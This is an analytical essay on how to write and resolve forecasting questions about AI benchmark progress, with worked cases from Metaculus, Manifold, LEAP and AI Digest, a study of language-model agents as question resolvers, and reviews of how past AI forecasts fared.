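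> | Field | Benchmark | First source |
> |---|---|---|
> | Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI |
> | Natural sciences | FrontierScience | CAISI |
> | Software engineering | PortBench | CAISI |
> | Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | CAISI |
> | Professional work | GDPval, public tasks | Any independent evaluator that uses professionals as graders |
>
> 1. **Models.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A modified version of another open-weight model counts as a separate model. "GPT-6.2 Astra" means the model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, without later updates.
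> 2. **Scores to match.** The question opens on 15 January 2027 and lists Astra's five scores as of 31 December 2026. If no independent evaluator has tested Astra on one of the benchmarks by then, the writer replaces that benchmark before the question opens.
> 3. **Test conditions.** Both models must have had the same scaffold, tools, token limit, number of attempts and feedback. If the evaluator ran each task several times, the score is the average, not the best attempt. The resolver uses the most precise figures available.
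> 4. **Source order.** If the first source hasn't tested the open-weight model, the resolver uses another independent evaluator that has tested both models and published its conditions. If several have, the earliest to publish counts. Scores from the developer of either model don't count.
> 5. **Versions.** Both scores must come from the same benchmark version and answer key. A newer version counts only if the evaluator has also tested the original GPT-6.2 Astra on it. The resolver accepts corrections only until the question resolves, and ignores any score that the evaluator has withdrawn.
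> 6. **Missing scores.** Evaluators have until 31 March 2028 to publish scores for models released by the deadline. If no model has passed in all five fields by then, the question resolves No, unless some model has passed in at least two fields and failed in none, in which case the forecasting site annuls the question.
> 7. **Fallback clause.** A benchmark or evaluator that changes its name keeps its place in the table. If, by 31 March 2028, no independent evaluator has published a score for any open-weight model released in 2027 on two or more of the benchmarks, the site annuls the question.

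Each rule is there to prevent a particular failure:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Models | A dispute over whether a modified Kimi model counts, or a change in the target when OpenAI updates Astra |
| Scores to match | An argument in 2027 about what Astra scored in 2026, when it may no longer be available for testing |
| Test conditions | A verdict that depends on the scaffold or on five attempts against one |
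| Source order | A choice between an independent score and a higher one from the developer after forecasters have committed themselves |
| Versions | A comparison between an old scale and a new one, or between a corrected answer key and a faulty one |
| Missing scores | An automatic No for a strong model that nobody has finished testing |
| Fallback clause | A No that only reflects an evaluator's decision to stop testing |

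The rules have drawbacks. Requiring the same scaffold may understate the performance of an open-weight model that works best with its developer's software. If a question is annulled, people can forecast for a year and receive no score, though the alternative would reward them for predicting CAISI's testing plans. GDPval is the weakest of the five choices because there may be no independent score for Astra by the end of December. If there isn't one, the writer will have to find another measure of professional work before the question opens.

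## Resolving questions when the evidence is incomplete or disputed

Even good criteria can leave the resolver with a difficult decision. An evaluator may skip one of the benchmarks, or publish a score without saying how many attempts the model had. Some forecasters will lose points whatever the resolver decides, so it helps to work in a fixed order, which makes it harder to pick an answer first and justify it afterwards:

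1. *Read the criteria as written.* List every condition before looking at any scores.
2. *Collect the scores with their conditions.* For each score, record the source, benchmark version, prompts, tools and number of attempts.
3. *Test the result under each reasonable reading.* If every reading gives the same answer, the ambiguity doesn't matter.
4. *Consult stated intent.* If the readings disagree, look at what the writer said the question was for, preferably while it was still open.
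5. *Resolve, delay or annul.* Resolve if one answer remains. Delay if the missing evidence is likely to arrive and the criteria allow a wait. Otherwise, annul.

The written resolution criteria take priority because forecasters relied on them. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and follows their text "whenever possible". The criteria override any conflicting background information published with the question.

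### Whether Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4

A question on the play-money site Manifold shows why the order matters. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4 by* required a model from Meta with a higher average score than GPT-4 on three benchmarks by the end of 2024. The best candidate was Llama 3.1 405B:

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score in the criteria | Llama's published score |
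|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.3% (few-shot) | None |
| MMLU | 86.4% (few-shot) | 88.6% (zero-shot, with step-by-step reasoning) |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | 96.3% | 96.9% (zero-shot) |

In a few-shot test, the model sees some worked examples before each question. In a zero-shot test, it sees none. The criteria didn't cover a missing score or a difference in prompts, which leaves at least three readings:

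- *All three benchmarks count, whatever the prompts.* GPT-4's average is 92.7%, so Llama needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag. It could have trailed GPT-4 there by almost 3 points and still won.
- *Only benchmarks with published scores count.* Llama wins by 92.8% to 91.4%.
- *HellaSwag and MMLU scores must be few-shot.* Llama has no valid score on either, so the comparison is impossible.

The question's creator resolved it Yes. They hadn't found a reliable HellaSwag score, probably because of contamination, so they relied on Llama's lead on the other two benchmarks and its higher rating on Chatbot Arena, which the criteria didn't mention. Yes is easier to justify under the first reading, because Llama would have lost only if it had done noticeably worse than GPT-4 on HellaSwag.

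The prompts are a bigger worry. If step-by-step reasoning accounted for Llama's whole lead on MMLU, the model would have needed more than 94.7% on HellaSwag, and it is much less certain that it would have scored that high. Because Llama's weights were public, the question's creator could have delayed the resolution and asked someone to run both tests with few-shot prompts. That would have resolved the question as written, though a contaminated HellaSwag score would have been weak evidence of the model's ability.

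The creator also had to decide whether Llama was "open source". One trader objected that it was only open-weight, and the creator replied that authoritative sources disagreed. Question writers can avoid this argument by specifying an "open-weight" model.

### Annulment in practice

Metaculus has two ways to end a question without an answer. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for example because reports conflict or an expected source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the question itself is unclear even though the facts are known, or when a key assumption turned out to be false. Until April 2023, it used "Ambiguous" for both cases. Forecasters get no score either way, so the distinction matters mostly to people who study old questions.

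*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled. Metaculus describes three common causes. The criteria may not cover what happened, or they may depend on an unstated assumption, such as that a source will keep the same method. A question may also have no clear way to resolve No, so that the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment. A missing source doesn't always lead to annulment, because Metaculus tries to find an equivalent one unless the question has its own fallback clause.

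#### Questions about GPT-4 and the frontier

Several questions from 2023 asked when other models would catch up with GPT-4 or the frontier. Lawrence (2023) asked in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* when a Chinese model would beat GPT-4's MMLU score. The median forecast was 26 May 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question that September. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1 of* whether a frontier open-source model would exist on 1 January in each of several years.

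Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* asked whether open-source developers would match GPT-4 by the end of 2026. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* left the choice of benchmarks for later.

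| Site | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A Chinese model beats GPT-4's few-shot MMLU score | Annulled |
| Metaculus | A frontier open-source model exists on 1 January | 2024: No; 2025: Yes; 2026: Annulled |
| Metaculus | A model as capable as the original GPT-4 is available for download before 2025 | Yes |
| Metaculus | An open-source model has GPT-4's capabilities before 2027 | Yes |
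| Manifold | A Meta model beats GPT-4's average on three benchmarks in 2024 | Yes |
| Manifold | An open-source model beats GPT-4 on benchmarks to be named later | N/A |

By Metaculus' definition, annulment means that something was wrong with the question, so the annulment of the question about Chinese models isn't evidence that none had caught up. Anyone resolving it would have had to decide which MMLU scores counted as few-shot, since developers such as Meta were publishing zero-shot results. For a question about timing, that choice can move the answer by months even if everyone agrees that the event has happened. This may or may not have contributed to the annulment.

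The yearly results for frontier models don't form a trend either. Metaculus gives 21 October 2025 as the resolution date for the whole group. If that date applies to the 2026 part, Metaculus annulled that part more than two months before 1 January 2026, so the decision can't have depended on which models existed on 1 January.

The two broad questions resolved Yes even though "as capable as" and "the capabilities of" are vague. The community forecast on both was 99%. Llama 3.1 405B was already available for download in 2024, and by Carlini's count it had matched GPT-4. Most readings of a vague question lead to the same resolution when the result is far from the threshold, so vagueness matters mainly when the result is close, which is also when people most want to know the answer.

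Manifold's N/A question failed at the first step of the procedure. It required an open-source model to beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks, and the creator never replaced the X with a number. The model's "codebase" also had to be freely available. Traders argued about whether that meant the training code, the weights or the training data, but the creator appeared inactive. One trader who expected a No under the written rules still held back, in case the site's moderators interpreted them differently.

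#### When to raise a problem

Forecasters can spot many of these problems early. Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4 by the end of* required an open model to come within 1% of GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which models judge each other's replies. One trader asked, "Which GPT-4?" and another asked whether GPT-4o counted.

Metaculus is most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, because forecasters can still easily update their forecasts. It may also clarify a question later if the criteria contradict each other, or if it can add detail without changing the meaning much. Once a question has closed, Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints about wording that nobody had questioned before.

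Traders on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* take a similar view. One treats a trader's demand for N/A as a strong sign that the market shouldn't resolve that way, presumably because losing traders have the most to gain from it. Another explains that people don't always ask about the rules before trading because a public question would reveal anything they had noticed that others missed. A resolver should therefore be suspicious of late complaints but still check whether they are correct.

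#### How annulment changes a forecast

Annulling questions can change what a forecast means, even though nobody gains or loses points on them. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar questions should resolve Yes, but a cautious resolver annuls 20 of those 60 because they look too close to call. The remaining 80 questions are split evenly between Yes and No. A forecaster who wants the best score should then enter 50%, although the true rate is 60%. The distortion would be smaller if the resolver applied the same caution to results just below the threshold.

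Letting people forecast whether a question will turn out to be invalid can make that risk visible. Gil describes how the prediction market Augur sold contracts that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. Traders could use them as insurance, and a high price was a sign to others that the question might be badly written. The idea has an incentive problem, because scammers made money in an earlier version of Augur by deliberately creating invalid questions.

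### Letter against intent

The fourth step, consulting intent, is the most controversial. David Manheim argues in *Systematizing Epistemics* that forecasting can learn from accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, which are predictable and easy to automate but leave loopholes. The international system relies more on general principles, which are harder to evade but work only if people trust whoever applies them.

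Manheim sees the same conflict between two groups with an interest in a forecast. Forecasters usually want clear rules. The people who read the forecast want an answer to the question its writer had in mind. Manheim's principles ask for questions that are clear, useful and possible to resolve, and for scoring that rewards honest forecasts. Several apply directly to the resolver:

- someone should choose the final decision-maker in advance;
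- forecasts are by default about events in the world, and not about what a source reports;
- when the wording is ambiguous, intent should guide the resolution.

One reader replied that Metaculus already relied heavily on rules and that it was unclear what Manheim wanted the site to change. The reader thought the harm from unpredictable resolutions outweighed the benefit of more faithful ones. The reader also believed that Polymarket had changed the criteria for its market on a US election, and had become less comfortable using it since.

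Manheim replied with a narrower claim, that intent should decide between interpretations only when the wording seems ambiguous. The reader still objected that people disagree about what is clear, citing a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to its author and to the reader, but not to another forecaster.

That objection is right, but the third step of the procedure makes it less serious. A resolver only has to list the readings that informed forecasters could defend, preferably ones they raised while the question was open, and check whether the answer changes from one reading to another. The resolver can do this without deciding whether the wording feels clear.

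Manheim's narrower rule also conflicts with an example in the original post. In that example, the criteria name source X, which stops updating, leaves an old number on its site and directs readers to source Y. Manheim would use Y to reflect reality, even though the criteria clearly name X. Metaculus avoids the conflict by announcing in advance that it will try to replace obsolete sources, so forecasters can treat a replacement as part of the rules.

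#### Clear wording that misses the point

A clearly worded question can still resolve on a spurious result. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* set a threshold of 86.4%. A trader pointed out that a model with only 13 billion parameters had technically reached it, "through clear data contamination", and asked whether such results counted. They did under the rules as written, because the score was the only criterion. The trader was right to ask while the market was open, because the creator could still exclude contaminated scores.

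A few extra words can keep a question from counting events it wasn't meant to cover. *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause deaths. It was meant to be about political conflict, but deaths from a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted. Manheim's version requires the death to occur "in a confrontation between different countries", which rules out such an accident.

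Adding detail to a question can also move it away from what readers care about. Manheim compares two questions about a US gun bill, H.R.2280. The first asks whether Democrats will pass that bill with 51 votes in the Senate. It is easy to resolve, but the answer would be No if Congress put the same measure into another bill. The second asks whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R.2280". This is closer to what readers want to know, but a resolver would have to decide which bills are similar enough. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that more precise criteria are more likely to differ from the headline.

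Gil explains that if forecasters expect a question's wording and intent to diverge, they forecast the wording, and readers get a probability for the wrong event. If forecasters don't expect this, readers get the forecast they wanted, but the forecasters lose points when the resolver follows the wording.

#### Two disputes about GPT-6.2 Astra

Two invented disputes show how this would work for the question about GPT-6.2 Astra. In the first, an open-weight model has passed in four fields by 31 March 2028, and an evaluator has promised to publish the model's GDPval score the following week. The site should annul the question because the criteria set a deadline and clearly require annulment in this situation, even though waiting would probably give a more useful answer.

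In the second case, CAISI tests Astra in December 2026, fixes a bug in its scaffold and then tests the open-weight model in October 2027. The criteria require "the same scaffold", which could mean the same software or exactly the same code. The rule is meant to prevent differences between scaffolds from affecting the verdict, so the resolver can accept the result if CAISI shows that the fix doesn't affect scores. Otherwise, the resolver should look for another evaluator. This works only if forecasters knew the purpose of the rule, so the question writer should publish the reason for each rule with the criteria.

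### Leaving the decision to people

Some questions depend on judgment from the start. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that open-source models would soon be "unbeatable". A Manifold question, which resolved No, let the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky decide whether this had come true by the end of 2025. The rules called for Yes only if open-source models were decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones, and No if it was hard to tell.

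Defaulting to No made close cases easy to decide. It also meant that forecasters had to enter a lower probability than they assigned to LeCun being right, because he could be right without it being obvious. The No resolution is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap was.

An arbiter can settle a dispute without being sure of the answer. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. The two sides couldn't agree on the meaning of "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". One candidate was a company's test kitchen, which initially gave its food away. The bettors chose an arbiter, who decided the bet but was still unsure the decision was correct.

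#### The Resolution Council

In 2019 a group of AI researchers, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, volunteered to judge questions that no published score could settle, for any forecasting project that asked. One example was whether AI would be able to learn superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. The technology might exist even if nobody had built such a player. Instead of the question resolving No in that case, the council could decide whether it was more than 95% confident that a team with certain resources would succeed in building one.

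The council could also compare results on different benchmarks, as it did for the question about the high-school mathematics exam, which had a clause accepting an "equally impressive" result elsewhere. This prevents a question from resolving No only because researchers moved to another benchmark. But "equally impressive" has no scale, so experts might disagree about whether 95% on an easier exam was as impressive as 70% on the original. A council is more reliable when the result is far beyond the threshold than when it is close.

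Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The resolution criteria name a person or group with authority to decide, and Metaculus may appoint a replacement if a member is unavailable. This makes annulment less likely, but forecasters then have to predict the council's decision as well as the models' performance. The decision is easier to predict if council members explain in advance how they would decide a few borderline cases.

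#### A percentage that wasn't a probability

Using a panel of judges can make forecasts harder to understand, as in LEAP's question about scenarios of AI progress. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. No measurement can show which description fits best, so LEAP plans to ask its panelists in 2030. The survey asked people to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario.

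The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. LEAP's report first presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario, while a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose it. After critics pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

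The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, this forecaster expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, 10% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

A second forecaster might see only a 5% chance of rapid progress but expect 21% of the panel to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't happen. That forecaster's expected share is also 24%, though the two forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress differ by a factor of four.

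The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. If it used absolute error, the first forecaster's best answer would be 10%, the share the panel is most likely to produce. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so we can't recover the experts' probabilities from the 23%.

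The institute asked experts to predict the panel's choice because it wanted answers it could score in 2030. It also considers the panel's collective judgment more trustworthy than any one member's. The best solution is probably a critic's proposal to ask first for the probability of each scenario and then, separately, for a forecast of the panel's choice. Readers would then learn what experts believe, and LEAP could still score the forecasts of the panel's choice.

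### Language models as resolvers

Resolving questions by hand takes time. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested whether language models could do it. In January 2026 they used AI agents with internet access to resolve 1,499 questions that other agents had written a few months earlier. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, one with a different prompt. If their answers differed, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further answer.

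An expert forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. The system had answered Yes instead of No once and No instead of Yes once, and it had answered two questions that it should have annulled. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be between about 2% and 10%.

The system was much worse at annulling questions than that rate suggests. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should be annulled, and the system had annulled one of them. Across all 1,499 questions, it annulled five. If the expert's 3% held for the full set, it should have annulled about 45, although three cases are too few for a firm estimate. The Gemini agents wouldn't have annulled any on their own. They tended to rely on the short extracts in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

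One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain awards on its website between two dates. Gemini checked the current page, found that it was last updated in that period, and gave an answer. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either concluded that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page. The current page can also be misleading for a question about a model leaderboard, because the scores shown in January may differ from those on 31 December.

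The agents also had trouble using databases that require a search form, working with long PDFs and proving that something obscure hadn't happened. All three problems could affect a benchmark question. For instance, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that no evaluator has tested a model, and developers often put test conditions deep inside a long report.

Disagreement between agents is a useful sign that a question needs checking. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 9%. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking only the disputed ones would take about 28 hours, compared with 325 for all of them. But agreement between copies of the same model is weak evidence that an answer is right, since they can make the same mistake. The two copies with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on about 100.

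Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with 8% on Metaculus, and treat this as evidence of good question writing. The lower rate may also reflect shorter deadlines. Their questions ended within three months, whereas many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. Few if any of their questions concerned AI benchmarks, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. For now, it seems sensible to have models collect scores and test conditions, and a person check any question where the agents disagree or the criteria don't quite fit.

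### A forecast that only seemed settled

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five categories, Cotra gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. A post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), assessed them as of 13 August:

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
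|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival | Not done |
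| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The mathematics paper had looked like the clearest surprise. AI agents had recently settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs that software had checked, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been met. When Cotra said so on social media, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. The forecast's wording was "write a paper", but Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics. Cotra judged the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

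Checking the answer under each reading of the question would have exposed the problem earlier. In August, the answer was Yes if the paper only had to contain publishable mathematics, but not yet if an AI also had to write a publishable explanation. Cotra thought an AI might still not have done that by the end of the year. The meaning of "write" could therefore change a 20% forecast's result by 200 points on Metaculus' simplest score, with No giving the higher score. Cotra's preferred reading is more credible because it counts against the original forecast.

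Cotra used Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol as assistant judges, and their answers sometimes differed. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised a children's party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated this unlikely. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer but left the result as unclear. Fable also initially counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked the models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

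## How benchmark forecasts have compared with outcomes

The ten forecasts were Cotra's alone, and most of them didn't involve a benchmark. Several larger sets of forecasts about AI have now resolved, some with hundreds of participants. They help show how well people predict benchmark scores and whether those scores track what people care about, such as useful work.

### Forecasts from before 2023

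In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four outcomes in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
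|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On Metaculus' simplest score, the superforecasters would have received −444 points for their Olympiad forecast and the experts −254.

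These four mistakes are related, though, because a general improvement in language models could cause all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The real figure is much higher, but it can't exceed the 2.3% they gave the least likely outcome, so they were badly surprised even on the most generous reading.

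The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate in the rest of the tournament. Participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. For example, they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. But assuming no change would have been wrong for all four AI outcomes.

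#### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prizes for accurate forecasters. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. For each one, Prieto found where the result fell in the community's forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, about half the results should be above the median, a tenth in the top tenth of the distribution, and so on.

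Forecasters showed no overall bias, but only because their errors in different categories cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of new AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, though chance could explain that. Whether they were too cautious about "AI progress" therefore depends on which measures are counted.

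Some of those measures had little to do with AI, such as the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto also warns that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines, and that most questions ended before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

The forecasts weren't very accurate either. Someone who treated every allowed value as equally likely would score 0. The tournament's average was 0.7, compared with 2.2 for similar questions across Metaculus. Questions with more forecasters didn't have better scores, perhaps because even the least popular ones had about 25.

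### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best recent test of benchmark forecasts is AI Digest's survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest, which later helped create the 2026 survey described earlier, recruited forecasters mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI counts 421 of them. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

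| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
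| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column covers the minority of forecasters who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue. These forecasters had a realistic sense of how uncertain benchmark scores were but were overconfident about revenue.

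The forecasters' largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some thought the tasks were too hard for AI and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were therefore partly about what companies would disclose, which is another case of the trivial pathway.

#### Two wrong forecasts that averaged out

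The combined median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was nearly perfect, but it is less impressive than it looks because it fell between the medians of two groups that were both wrong. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 24%, compared with the previous record of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that this score was already higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. Their median turned out to be about 30 points too low, while the median from people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

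Other forecasters made different errors. The small groups who answered the same questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* were closer on Cybench (70%) and OSWorld (71%) but predicted 89% on SWE-bench Verified. Another Metaculus forecast, listed alongside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), put FrontierMath at 65%, 24 points too high. The Metaculus group's revenue forecast of $16.3 billion was almost the same as the survey's median and about as far off.

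### How resolution choices changed the results

Several results in the table depend on decisions that someone made after the forecasts were in.

Epoch AI's analysis originally gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, the figure that also appears in Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The survey's organisers later changed the result to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Epoch's description of the forecast as "fairly close" fits the first figure better than the second. The forecasters were also partly predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet, because an update in July 2025 altered most of OSWorld's tasks and about a tenth of the tasks use live information from the web.

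On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that a model starts with and 1 is that of a human expert's solution. The forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, but that result is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven tasks. Its average on all seven would have been 1.09 if it had equalled the human solution on the other two, and 0.81, far below the forecast, if it had made no progress on either. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have done better than Gemini, but nobody had scores for them.

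According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Its model solved 32 of them, or 82%. The missing task made little difference, because the score on all 40 would have been either 80% or 82.5%.

Later forecasters of FrontierMath scores started from OpenAI's own figure of about 24%, but the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 19%. The record on Epoch's tests alone rose by about 22 points in a year, compared with the roughly 17 points that forecasters would calculate from 24% and 40.7%.

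#### The risk ratings

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings in four categories. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 40% for persuasion and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI abolished the persuasion category in April 2025, so that question could not be resolved. It raised the other three ratings, including the one forecasters had thought least likely to rise.

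The largest forecasting error came partly from how people read the criterion. A model could earn the higher chemical and biological rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help to create a known one. Many forecasters explained why the first was unlikely and paid too little attention to the second, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met.

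The rating also depended on the company's judgment, so a Yes didn't necessarily mean that anyone had demonstrated the danger. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions pointed out that Anthropic had adopted stricter biological safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, which is a weaker claim than saying they were needed.

#### An outdated starting point for revenue

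AI Digest gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12), but the OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure may explain about 40% of the error. The forecast would still have been $8 billion too low, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

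### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) describes, with dates and numbers, how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on several choices:

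| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine the predictions | Average by category: 58% to 66% of the predicted pace | Combine all 15 directly: 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| Which prediction to compare METR's time horizon with | The graph published with the scenario, which contained an error: 66% | A typical run of the underlying model: 104% |
| Which SWE-bench Verified score to use for Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5%: about a fifth of the predicted gain | 80%: about three-fifths of the predicted gain |

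The AI Futures Project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less important than what models can do. That is a good reason, but the organisation was grading its own forecast and could see how the choice affected the result. It deserves some credit for publishing both figures and preferring the less flattering one.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, reports the higher score for Opus 4.1 and calls the scenario's prediction of 85% by mid-2025 remarkably close. The two scores probably differ because one evaluation let the model make several attempts at each task. The scenario didn't specify how many attempts were allowed, so careful readers could disagree about whether the prediction had nearly come true.

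A wrong estimate of the starting point can also make a forecast look wrong about the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicted how much AI would speed up AI research. After publication, a trial by METR led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The prediction therefore received a very low grade, even though the speed-up had grown during the year. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said that this was arguably unfair to the scenario.

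In July 2026, AI Futures Project added a note to its review that put the pace of progress nearer 75%, up from its earlier estimate, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Faster progress may explain the increase, but the newer assessment also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. The largest error it found was in the prediction of how many Americans would consider AI an important issue. The update suggests that the polling question may have been a poor choice, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though the poll result hadn't changed.

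### LEAP's first outcomes

LEAP, the recurring survey of experts and superforecasters, is too recent to have much of a track record. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

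In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, arrived in November 2026. The experts were right to think that the event was more likely than not, but only their forecasts for earlier dates could show how much its timing surprised them.

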